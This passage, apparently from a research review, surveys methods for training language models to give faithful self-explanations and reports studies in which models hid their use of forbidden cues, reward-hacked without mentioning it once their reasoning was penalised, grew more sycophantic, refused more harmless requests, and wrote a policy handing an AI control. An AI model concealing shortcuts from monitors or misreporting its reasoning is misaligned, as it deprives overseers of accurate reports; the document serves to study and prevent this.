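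A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. With $N$ pairs of explanations, and with $F(u_i)$ and $F(v_i)$ as the scores of the faithful and unfaithful one, the measure's diagnosticity is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i,\qquad d_i=\begin{cases}1 & F(u_i)>F(v_i)\\ 0.5 & F(u_i)=F(v_i)\\ 0 & F(u_i)<F(v_i)\end{cases}$$

A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and random scores give 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers planted each belief by stating it in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the belief. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three of the four tasks.

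| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Filler Token | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

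CC-SHAP mostly scores close to chance. On the fourth task, analogies between capital cities, it scored 0.35 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma with explanations after the answer. These extreme values mean little, because the edits for that task mostly failed. The real capitals appear too often in the models' training data for the edits to override them.

Filler Token did best overall, but this test may favour it. To check their edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities the edited model assigned to the explanations in each pair. In the fact-checking task, it assigned the faithful one a higher probability in nearly every pair. Choosing the more probable explanation would therefore have beaten every measure in the table on that task, although probability does not measure faithfulness. A measure can evidently do well by detecting that an explanation contradicts the prompt. Doing well on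 this test is weak evidence for a measure, and near-chance performance is stronger evidence against it.

The statements "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" express different beliefs, but they depend on the words of the question in almost the same way. A comparison of question words may therefore have little chance of detecting the difference. This partly excuses CC-SHAP's result, but it is also a real limit of such measures, because many answers depend on what a model knows, and an explanation can cite the wrong piece of knowledge while depending on the right words in the question.

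The Spearman scores from the central study have not been tested this way, although they meet both requirements, since they can be computed for a text that somebody else wrote and each text gets its own score. Testing a thousand pairs would take 3,000 attribution vectors, three per pair, which is a small fraction of the number that Admoni and colleagues computed for their bank of 428,000 explanations. A fairer version of the test would plant the reason for the answer in the question itself, for example by fine-tuning a model to prefer whichever option contains a certain word. The researchers could then compare explanations that state this preference with explanations that give a respectable reason instead. Running the test with both LIME and LIG would show whether either method gives the honest explanations higher scores. If neither does, there is little point in training models to raise the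 score.

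## Training on other definitions of consistency

Researchers can also define consistency as whether an explanation supports the model's answer, or as whether it predicts what the model does in other cases. Neither definition requires an attribution method, and both give scores that take little enough compute to use throughout training.

### Support for the answer

Zhao and Daumé start from the principle that a faithful explanation cannot support both an answer and its opposite. In their example, GPT-4 gives essentially the same reason to explain why a hotel review is truthful and why it is deceptive, which is that the review uses a lot of positive language. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, but the reason can't account for choosing one verdict over the other.

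Their measure is Prediction-EXplanation consistency (PEX), the change in the log-odds of the answer when the model also reads the explanation:

$$\mathrm{PEX}=\log\frac{P(a\mid q,e)}{P(\lnot a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(\lnot a\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the model's answer, $\lnot a$ the opposite answer and $e$ the explanation. Zhao and Daumé count scores below 0 as inconsistent and, following a convention in statistics, scores above 2 as consistent.

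By Bayes' rule, PEX should also equal the log of how much more likely the model is to write $e$ for $a$ than for $\lnot a$. If the model is equally likely to write "positive language" for both verdicts, the score is zero. Zhao and Daumé computed the first version because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on its length. But a language model's responses to different prompts may not follow Bayes' rule, so the two versions may give different scores.

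The researchers tested Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B on 1,600 hotel reviews and 2,000 product reviews, half of them truthful and half deceptive. The original models did little better than guessing, so the researchers first trained them to classify reviews, which raised their F1 scores to 94% for hotels and 93% for products. The share of explanations with a PEX below zero was 62% for Yi, 75% for Llama and 86% for Mistral. DPO raised PEX by between 1.8 and 6.6 points. With natural logarithms, the smallest gain multiplies the odds of the answer by 6 and the largest by more than 700.

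Zhao and Daumé scored all explanations with the classifier as it was before DPO. This resembles the B–T setting and keeps the preference labels from going out of date as the explainer changes.

### Confidence and persuasion

A change in log-odds can differ a lot from what we would ordinarily call support, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | PEX |
|---|---|---|
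| 99% | 95% | −1.65 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 2.31 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.79 |

The explanation in the first row counts as inconsistent, even though the model still favours its answer by 19 to 1 after reading it. The second row's explanation counts as consistent because it removes a little doubt. The explanation in the last row turns a weak preference into a strong one but still falls short of the threshold.

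Many negative scores may have little to do with the content of the explanations. The classifiers were trained to give a verdict straight after the review, and PEX inserts an analysis between the two, which they never saw in training. If they were already very confident, almost any inserted text might lower their confidence. For Mistral on hotel reviews, even the highest-scoring of the sampled explanations averaged −2.1, and it seems unlikely that dozens of attempts per review rarely produced a supporting reason. Scoring a neutral text, such as a summary of the review, would show how much of the drop comes from the insertion itself. Zhao and Daumé conclude that explanations with negative scores must logically be unfaithful, but this is too strong without that control.

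This problem affects DPO less. The second term of PEX is the same for every explanation of one answer, so their ranking depends only on the model's confidence in that answer given each explanation. DPO therefore favours the explanations that make this confidence highest.

A persuasive explanation can score highly on PEX even if it is made up, because PEX does not check facts. Suppose a model calls a hotel review deceptive and explains that the guest praises a rooftop pool, but the hotel has no pool. The model could have invented the claim about the missing pool and still score highly. If the model had actually based its answer on the review's length, an honest explanation might score badly because it might do little to raise the model's confidence in that answer.

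*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) makes a similar objection to MARIO, an earlier method that rewards explanations for leading a separate model to the correct answer. It argues that this reward favours persuasive justifications and may suppress the disclosure of biases. PEX instead uses the model's own answer and judgement, but it creates much the same incentive to persuade.

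The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé tried three versions and found Kendall correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.56 between the resulting scores, which they describe as relatively robust. At those values, two versions rank a random pair of explanations in the same order about 64% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In their main example of an improvement, Mistral judged a hotel review truthful, partly because it "mentions an alternative hotel", which the model more often treats as a sign of deception. After DPO, its explanation scored higher. However, the prompt that elicited the explanations contained a sample written by GPT-4, and the sample's first reason for calling a review truthful is that it suggests an alternative hotel. Mistral may have copied that reason. The original explanation's low PEX score was correct, but the inconsistency may have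 come from the prompt.

### The student-model test

Zhao and Daumé also tested whether the explanations became more useful. They trained a student model on 10 or 20 reviews with the teacher's verdicts and explanations, then asked it to predict the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. The student was the same kind of model as the teacher but had not learned to classify reviews. The table gives the student's F1 score, averaged over the two training sizes.

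| Explanations given to the student | Yi, hotels | Yi, products | Llama, hotels | Llama, products | Mistral, hotels | Mistral, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 88.6 | 55.5 | 83.2 |
| From the teacher before DPO | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.3 | 89.2 | 66.2 | 85.2 |
| From the teacher after DPO | 70.9 | 85.2 | 63.4 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 86.7 |

The students did better with the DPO explanations in all six cases, which is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than anything in the central study. The largest gain, an average of 9.7 points for Yi on products, is the least certain. The score rose from 68.0 ± 11.8 to 81.9 ± 8.1 with 10 training reviews, and from 82.9 ± 2.7 to 88.4 ± 3.1 with 20.

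After DPO, Mistral's explanations of its hotel verdicts still had a negative average PEX score, but they helped its student more than the explanations from before DPO. The sign of a PEX score therefore seems to matter less than how it ranks against other scores.

The test does not establish that the explanations became more faithful. The teachers classify most reviews correctly, so any text that teaches a student to recognise fake reviews will also help it predict the teacher. DPO may have made the explanations more informative about fake reviews without making them describe the teacher's reasoning more accurately. Mayne and colleagues' control could check this by training the student on explanations from a different teacher that gave the same verdicts and measuring how much of the gain remains.

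### Rules that predict behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to describe how it handles a class of requests, and counts the description as consistent if it predicts the model's response to a request from that class. This definition doesn't involve persuading anyone of an answer. The model writes the description and the response separately, each without seeing the other.

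Let $m$ be the description, $y$ the response, and $\phi(m,y)$ a score for how well they agree. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\phi(m,y)\bigl(\lambda\log\pi(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\log\pi(m\mid x_m)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $x$ is the request and $x_m$ is the prompt for the description. With $\lambda=0$, training changes only the descriptions, with $\lambda=1$ it changes only the responses, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it changes both. At each step the model writes several candidate descriptions, and the algorithm scores each against the model's most likely response and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It treats candidate responses in the same way.

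Unlike the central study, this method trains online, which is practical because scoring takes only a few short model calls. A full run on Llama 3.1 8B took about 24 hours on one GPU.

The first task has an exact measure of consistency. Pres and colleagues trained Llama to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model saw sequences of flips for every coin but learned to state the probability for only half of them. Self-CTRL then trained it to state probabilities that fit its own flips for 40 of the remaining coins. The score is the average log-probability of the flips under the stated value. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 gives the highest score, −0.61, while stating 0.5 gives −0.69 and stating 0.9 gives −0.76.

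For the 10 coins left out of this training, the $R^2$ between stated and simulated probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model taught the true values of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so Self-CTRL did as well on new coins without being given any true values.

In the second task, on refusals, the model had to state a rule in two or three sentences for what it would and wouldn't write in a category of requests, such as those involving privacy. A jury then judged whether its responses followed the rule. The jury was the original Llama under eight different instructions to favour utilitarian, deontological or other moral views. The jurors should disagree if the rule is vague but not if it is precise.

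To test the result, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. Like Mayne and colleagues, they measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction the rule provided. Training only the rules raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81, or about 95% accuracy with the rule and 73% without it. Training only the responses cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 15% to 0.5%. Training both gave a prediction score of 0.66 and a HarmBench success rate of 3.5%.

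Training only the responses also lowered the prediction measure to −0.29, apparently because the model became easier to predict without the rule, not because its rules became misleading. The figures imply that Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73% to 78.5%, while its accuracy with the rule hardly moved, from about 71% to 72%.

Training had little measurable effect on ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about two points of the original 62%, though 200 questions are too few to rule out a modest loss. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10% when training changed only the responses, although the paper also implies a starting rate of 3%. Refusing one harmless request in ten would annoy most users, but the abstract describes the refusal rate as not substantially higher.

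### Consistency by narrowing the rule

When a model's rule conflicts with its response, training can change either one, and the two choices can have opposite effects on safety. In one case, a user asked the model to read admissions statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model's rule prohibited content promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help. Training the responses led it to refuse. Training the rules instead led it to state that it would not give suicide instructions, recipes for explosives or the addresses of public figures. It still offered to help, but its consistency score rose from 0 to 1.

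The new rule is arguably more honest, because the model does help with such requests. Developers can also see from it that something needs fixing, which Pres and colleagues consider a benefit. But a reader has to notice that discrimination is no longer on the list.

Another request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. The trained rule for this category, which covers human control over AI, was not to help with hacking credit card systems. The model wrote the policy and again scored 1. The jurors evidently failed to follow their instruction to vote "no" if a rule addressed a different topic from the request.

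Given a rule that prohibits only extreme content, Gemini would predict that the model will help with almost everything else. If the model did help with nearly all 400 borderline requests, those predictions would be highly accurate even without further detail in the rule. In a related test, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under each rule, and the rate of actual refusals rose from 36% to 92%. Part of this increase may be due to easier requests. For one trained rule against helping with identity theft, Gemini asked how to find a person's Social Security number, which most models would refuse whatever their stated rules.

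In early, less successful versions of the training, the model claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every category. Asking for concrete criteria and adding a reward for engaging with requests prevented this. The method also worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything in the training data. When a model always complies, a vague rule and a precise one fit its behaviour equally well, so training does not favour the precise one.

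A model's general description of itself may also be accurate without reflecting self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' direct descriptions of their own tendencies scored 0.04 for predicting their behaviour, while descriptions of AI assistants in general scored 0.16.

### Explanations of particular changes

Other methods check explanations against specific edits to a question, which avoids vague rules. Cheah and colleagues use the word-insertion test as a reward. An explanation gets 1 if it mentions an inserted phrase that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Training raised the correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to as much as 0.69 on datasets not used in training.

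Models trained with SFT to say whether an insertion had changed their answer learned to do this well, with correlations above 0.66. But they still failed to mention the influential phrases when asked to explain their decisions. A model may therefore be able to identify an influence on its answer without mentioning it in an ordinary explanation.

The gains from such training can be narrow. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. Prediction improved by 35 points when the alteration removed a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by 2 points for more general alterations. Training on cues in favour of an answer did not help with cues against one. Cheah and colleagues likewise found little transfer between inserting random words and inserting a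 user's opinion.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, report a result that is encouraging for offline methods. They trained models to state how removing a cue would change their answers, using labels from before training. The models' behaviour drifted during training, so some labels became wrong. When a penalty limited the drift, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of the cases where it differed from the old labels, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

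Outdated labels may therefore do less harm than expected, as long as the model stays close to its starting point. It is unclear whether this applies to the central study, because its labels come from comparing rankings, whereas a statement about a removed cue is either right or wrong.

### Self-consistency as a general training goal

Much of the team behind Self-CTRL makes a broader case for this kind of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training scores each response separately and therefore misses failures that appear only across responses. If a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, each conversation may look sensible alone. The fault becomes visible when two users with opposite opinions ask the same question. They propose adding a consistency term to the usual training objective $J$:

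$$\max_\theta\;J(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\bigr]$$

The function $\phi$ scores whether the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ fit together, given how the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of consistency. Answers to two paraphrases of a question should match, and the model should not call two contradictory statements both true. A response that describes the model's behaviour should fit its other responses, so faithful explanation is a special case of consistency. The proposal is appealing because one training method could serve all these purposes, often without anyone supplying correct answers.

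Someone still has to write $\phi$, which might be as hard as specifying good behaviour directly. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses agree is easier than producing responses that do, and that language models can do the checking. The Self-CTRL experiments cast some doubt on this. The paper reports that jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether it followed the rule, and all eight wrongly accepted the credit card example. Larger judges would probably do better.

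A model could also satisfy $\phi$ trivially, for example by refusing everything. The proposed remedy is to also train for helpfulness or to limit how much training can change the model, and Self-CTRL suggests that this works reasonably well. The paper also considers whether larger models will make consistency training obsolete, as they did earlier hand-designed constraints. It argues that consistency training constrains behaviour but leaves the architecture free. The paper leaves open whether consistency reduces ability, but argues that some loss would be worth accepting for models that people can audit.

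The most serious objection is that a model can be consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But it usually increased sycophancy, here meaning that the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and strengthens stable ones.

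They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs increases misbehaviour if higher scores go with more misbehaviour, and reduces it if they go with less. The same reasoning applies to choosing explanations by PEX or Spearman score. If invented reasons tend to be more convincing, picking the explanation with the best PEX will select more of them.

The position paper cites Africa and Mani's result on sycophancy but doesn't explain how to prevent it. It also concedes that strong consistency training might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being evaluated and behave well only then. It replies that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive, but that would hold only if the training covered situations in which the model deceives. Self-CTRL says that its method may miss rare behaviour,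 and deception of that kind would presumably be rare in training data.

### The three targets compared

Suppose a model calls hotel reviews deceptive whenever they repeat the hotel's full name. The table gives explanations that each training target could rank wrongly.

| Target | Main example | Unfaithful explanation that may score well | Faithful explanation that may score badly |
|---|---|---|---|
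| Shared input evidence | Spearman score in the central study | "The hotel's name played no part in my verdict", which still depends on the name | One that gives the real reason but also discusses details that made the review look genuine |
| Support for the answer | PEX | "This hotel closed last year", if invented but convincing | "It repeats the hotel's full name", if the model finds this a weak reason once stated |
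| Prediction of behaviour | Self-CTRL | "I flag reviews that read like advertisements", if those reviews usually repeat the name | One that correctly describes an unusual case but says little about other reviews |

Prediction of behaviour has the most manageable weakness, because researchers can choose better test cases. The explanation about advertisements would fail if they tested it on reviews that read like advertisements but never name the hotel. Better test cases would not help PEX in the same way, because an invented reason can remain convincing however many reviews researchers test. They also would not help the Spearman score detect a false denial.

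Good test cases are easier to design when researchers already suspect the real reason for a model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes a step towards finding test cases automatically. It uses investigations of a model's behaviour to produce many edited prompts with known effects. Models trained to predict how these edits affect their own answers also got better at predicting the effect of planted hints.

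Attributions could still help researchers choose the edits. If LIME ranked the hotel's name highly, they could remove it and check whether the verdict changed. A mistaken attribution would only waste one test. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) relies more on such evidence, because it rewards a model when its answer is correct and when its chain of thought matches what an interpretability method finds. That reward is only as reliable as the interpretability method.

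## How ordinary preference training can make explanations less faithful

Most preference training aims for correct, polite and unbiased responses rather than consistent explanations. It often takes its scores from a reward model that receives only the text of the prompt and the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) found that such training can teach a model to leave out how it reached its answer. The experiments use chains of thought, so they are only indirect evidence about post-hoc explanations. But the problem is the same, because neither kind of text shows whether the stated reason produced the answer.

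### Why silence earns a higher reward

In one of Ferreira and colleagues' tasks, the prompt contains the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. To test how a reward model scores responses to such a prompt, they had Llama 3.3 70B write three responses to each of 200 problems. One was wrong, one was correct and admitted using the solution, and one was correct and didn't mention it. They scored all three with an open reward model with 27 billion parameters.

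Correct responses without an admission scored highest, followed by correct responses with an admission and then wrong answers. When the prompt omitted the instruction, correct responses scored well with or without an admission. The reward model can therefore detect and penalise rule-breaking only when it appears in the text.

Suppose a correct answer adds $c$ to the reward, an admission subtracts $a$, and the model solves a problem unaided with probability $p$. The last column uses invented values of $c=10$, $a=6$ and $p=0.5$.

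| Behaviour | Average reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem unaided | $pc$ | 5 |
| Copy the solution and admit it | $c-a$ | 4 |
| Copy the solution silently | $c$ | 10 |

Copying an answer without saying so scores highest whenever unaided attempts sometimes fail and admitting the copying lowers the score. Training can produce this behaviour without any plan to deceive. Some sampled responses leave out the source by chance, these score higher, and DPO makes similar responses more likely.

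### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

The maths task uses algebra word problems with multiple-choice answers. Each prompt includes a "math book" of three problems. Two are solved, and one of those is the question the model has to answer. In the pronoun task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about a client who has heard good things about a toolmaker's service. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Neither pronoun is correct, because the profession is the sentence's only clue to anyone's gender.

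Ferreira and colleagues measured how much a model relies on each cue by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Llama 3.1 8B relied on both cues before any further training. It got 74.8% of the maths problems right with the solution and 56.7% without it, yet acknowledged using the solution in only 1.6% of its responses. It chose the stereotypical pronoun 60.3% of the time with the profession and 55.6% without it.

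### What the reward models did to the explanations

The researchers first left the model unchanged and used the 27B reward model only to choose the best of 16 sampled responses. This raised maths accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But much of the accuracy gain is legitimate. Judging by the figures, selection also raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the solution was missing, so having the solution added 15.0 points after selection, compared with 18.8 before. The fall in acknowledgements amounts to two or three responses out of 254.

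The pronoun task is better evidence. Selection raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence included the profession, but only from 49.1% to about 51.5% when it didn't. Acknowledgements rose from 23.3% to 30.3%, less than half the 15.7-point rise in stereotypical choices with the profession included.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. For each prompt they sampled 10 responses, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair. They counted a response's reasoning as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

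- The answer matches the cue.
- The answer no longer matches once the cue is gone.
- The reasoning does not acknowledge the cue.

DPO with the 27B reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8% in the pronoun task and from 24.8% to 27.2% in the maths task. With a smaller 8B reward model, the pronoun figure was almost unchanged at 13.2%, so the effect depends on which reward model supplies the preferences.

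The largest effect in maths was on the 3B Llama with majority voting over 16 responses. DPO with the 27B reward model raised its accuracy from 51.3% to 88.7% with the solution and from 33.5% to 49.1% without it. The solution's contribution rose from 17.8 to 39.6 percentage points, while the acknowledgement rate stayed at zero.

These rates of unfaithfulness include some answers that changed by chance. Before DPO, naming the profession raised the 8B model's stereotypical choices by a net 4.8 points, but 13.7% of its explanations counted as unfaithful. At least 8.9% of the answers must therefore have switched away from the stereotypical pronoun when the profession was named. A stereotype can't explain those switches, and a similar number in the expected direction may also be due to chance. After DPO, the net effect was 17.6 points, close to the 20.8% that counted as unfaithful. The real increase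 in unfaithfulness may therefore be larger than the measured increase from 13.7% to 20.8%.

The acknowledgement rates are also uncertain in the pronoun task. Llama 3.3 70B labelled whether each response acknowledged the cue, and its labels matched the researchers' for 95 of 100 maths responses but only 79 of 100 pronoun responses. It classified 14.3% of the original model's responses as admitting to a stereotype about a profession even when the sentence didn't name one.

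### Adding evidence that the cue mattered

Ferreira and colleagues' repair gives the reward model some evidence about what drove the answer:

1. Sample a response to the original prompt.
2. Sample a response to the same prompt without the cue.
3. If the two answers differ, add a disclaimer to the first response. For the maths task it reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
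4. Score the response with the disclaimer included.

In version D, any difference between the answers triggers the disclaimer. Version C also requires the first answer to match the cue and the second not to. This makes the flags more accurate, but someone has to know the right answer or the stereotype beforehand.

The table shows the results, as percentages, for the pronoun task with the 27B reward model. The acknowledgement figures are for sentences that name the profession.

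| | Stereotypical choices, profession named | Stereotypical choices, "person" | Acknowledged | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 55.6 | 26.3 | 13.7 |
| DPO, text only | 65.9 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| DPO, version D | 64.1 | 54.3 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| DPO, version C | 62.4 | 53.0 | 29.5 | 12.3 |

Version D cut unfaithful explanations from 20.8% to 10.7%, which is below the rate before any DPO. But the model didn't simply stop stereotyping. With the profession named, its stereotypical choices fell by less than 2 points. The larger change was in sentences that said "person", where they rose by about 6. (With majority answers the two changes were more even, a fall of 6 points and a rise of 7.)

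One possible reason is that the model developed a stronger default pronoun. A model that always wrote "his" would never change its answer when the profession was removed, so it would never receive the disclaimer. If most of the professions in the test are stereotypically male, such a default would also raise the figure for "person". In some responses, the original model already justifies "his" as the conventional choice. A stronger default would really reduce the model's reliance on the profession, though probably not in the way the instruction was meant to achieve.

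The repair hardly worked in the maths task. The rate of unfaithful explanations was 27.2% with ordinary DPO, 28.3% with version D and 23.6% with version C. Version D also adds the disclaimer to many wrong answers, because a model that guesses will often guess differently the second time. The disclaimer then lowers the scores of both good and bad responses.

Even version C leaves an incentive to copy. The disclaimer appears only if the second, unaided attempt fails, which happens with probability $1-p$, so a silent copy earns $c-a(1-p)$ on average. An honest solution earns $pc-ap(1-p)$, because it also receives the disclaimer if it is correct and the second attempt happens to fail. The advantage of copying is

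$$(1-p)\,\bigl[c-a(1-p)\bigr]$$

With the earlier numbers, a silent copy earns 7 and an honest solution earns 3.5. Copying remains better as long as the reward for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for an admission, and the reward model scored correct answers with an admission above wrong ones. In the pronoun task neither answer is correct, so the reward for the stereotypical choice is presumably small and the disclaimer can outweigh it.

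Training with this repair also discourages use of the cue more than it encourages disclosure. Flagged responses receive the disclaimer whether or not their reasoning already mentions the cue, so disclosing it brings no extra reward.

The disclaimers worked better in best-of-16 selection than in DPO. With the 27B reward model, version C closed 41% of the gap between responses with and without the cue in maths, and 71% in the pronoun task. Selection can check every new response, whereas DPO has to generalise from the flagged examples. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, which suggests that the benefit comes from the information about which responses relied on the cue, not the wording.

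All of this requires researchers to know the cue in advance, because they have to remove it from the prompt and write a matching disclaimer. That is easy for a planted solution but harder for an influence that nobody suspects. Ferreira and colleagues propose using one language model to look for forbidden cues in each prompt and another to rewrite the prompt without them, but people would still have to list the kinds of cue to look for.

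### A penalty on written reasoning

Google observed a related effect in a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to reward hacking, while features of the solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were later 126, about 46 of them silent. Anyone who judged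 the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was going well.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one run of each kind. The penalty had the same fault as Ferreira and colleagues' reward model, since it reduced the reward for a shortcut when the model wrote about it.

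*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, the systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This removes the direct pressure on the model to hide those signs, but it also gives up the chance to improve the reasoning through training.

In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to admit when cues influenced them, then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that a cue in the prompt pointed to. After reinforcement learning, 6% of these models' responses exploited the cue without saying so, compared with 88% for models that had skipped the first step.

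The models still exploited the cues. The trained model acknowledged their influence 94% of the time, yet 6% of all its responses were silent hacks, so nearly every response must have been a hack. The method makes misbehaviour visible without reducing it. It may also have worked so well because the reward apparently depended only on the answer, so staying silent about the cues would not have raised it. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later preference training without checks on faithfulness might undo the effects of such training. A reward model that gives admissions lower scores would reward the model for leaving them out.

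### The same algorithm with different evidence

Ferreira and colleagues' pronoun experiment isolates the effect of the evidence behind the preferences. Both runs used the same starting model, algorithm and reward model, and differed only in the disclaimers. DPO made unfaithful explanations more common when the preferences were based on the text alone, and less common when they also reflected whether removing the cue changed the answer.

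The central study's attribution-based labels, which slightly improved consistency, also contain evidence about what drove the answer, but this evidence is much noisier than a direct test of one known cue. PEX provides no such evidence because it measures only how well an explanation supports the answer.

The comparison is inexact because the two studies trained different things. Ferreira and colleagues' preference pairs contain whole responses, so one update can make the model rely more on a cue and disclose it less. Admoni and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and trained only the explanation, which removes any direct reward for getting the answer by forbidden means. Their much larger $\beta$ also kept the model closer to its starting point.

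But evidence about the answer is not enough by itself. If a model copied the steps of the forbidden solution and presented them as its own reasoning, both the answer and the reasoning would depend on the solution's words, so the Spearman score would probably be high. To detect this, the preference signal would have to compare the solution's influence with the explanation's description of it.
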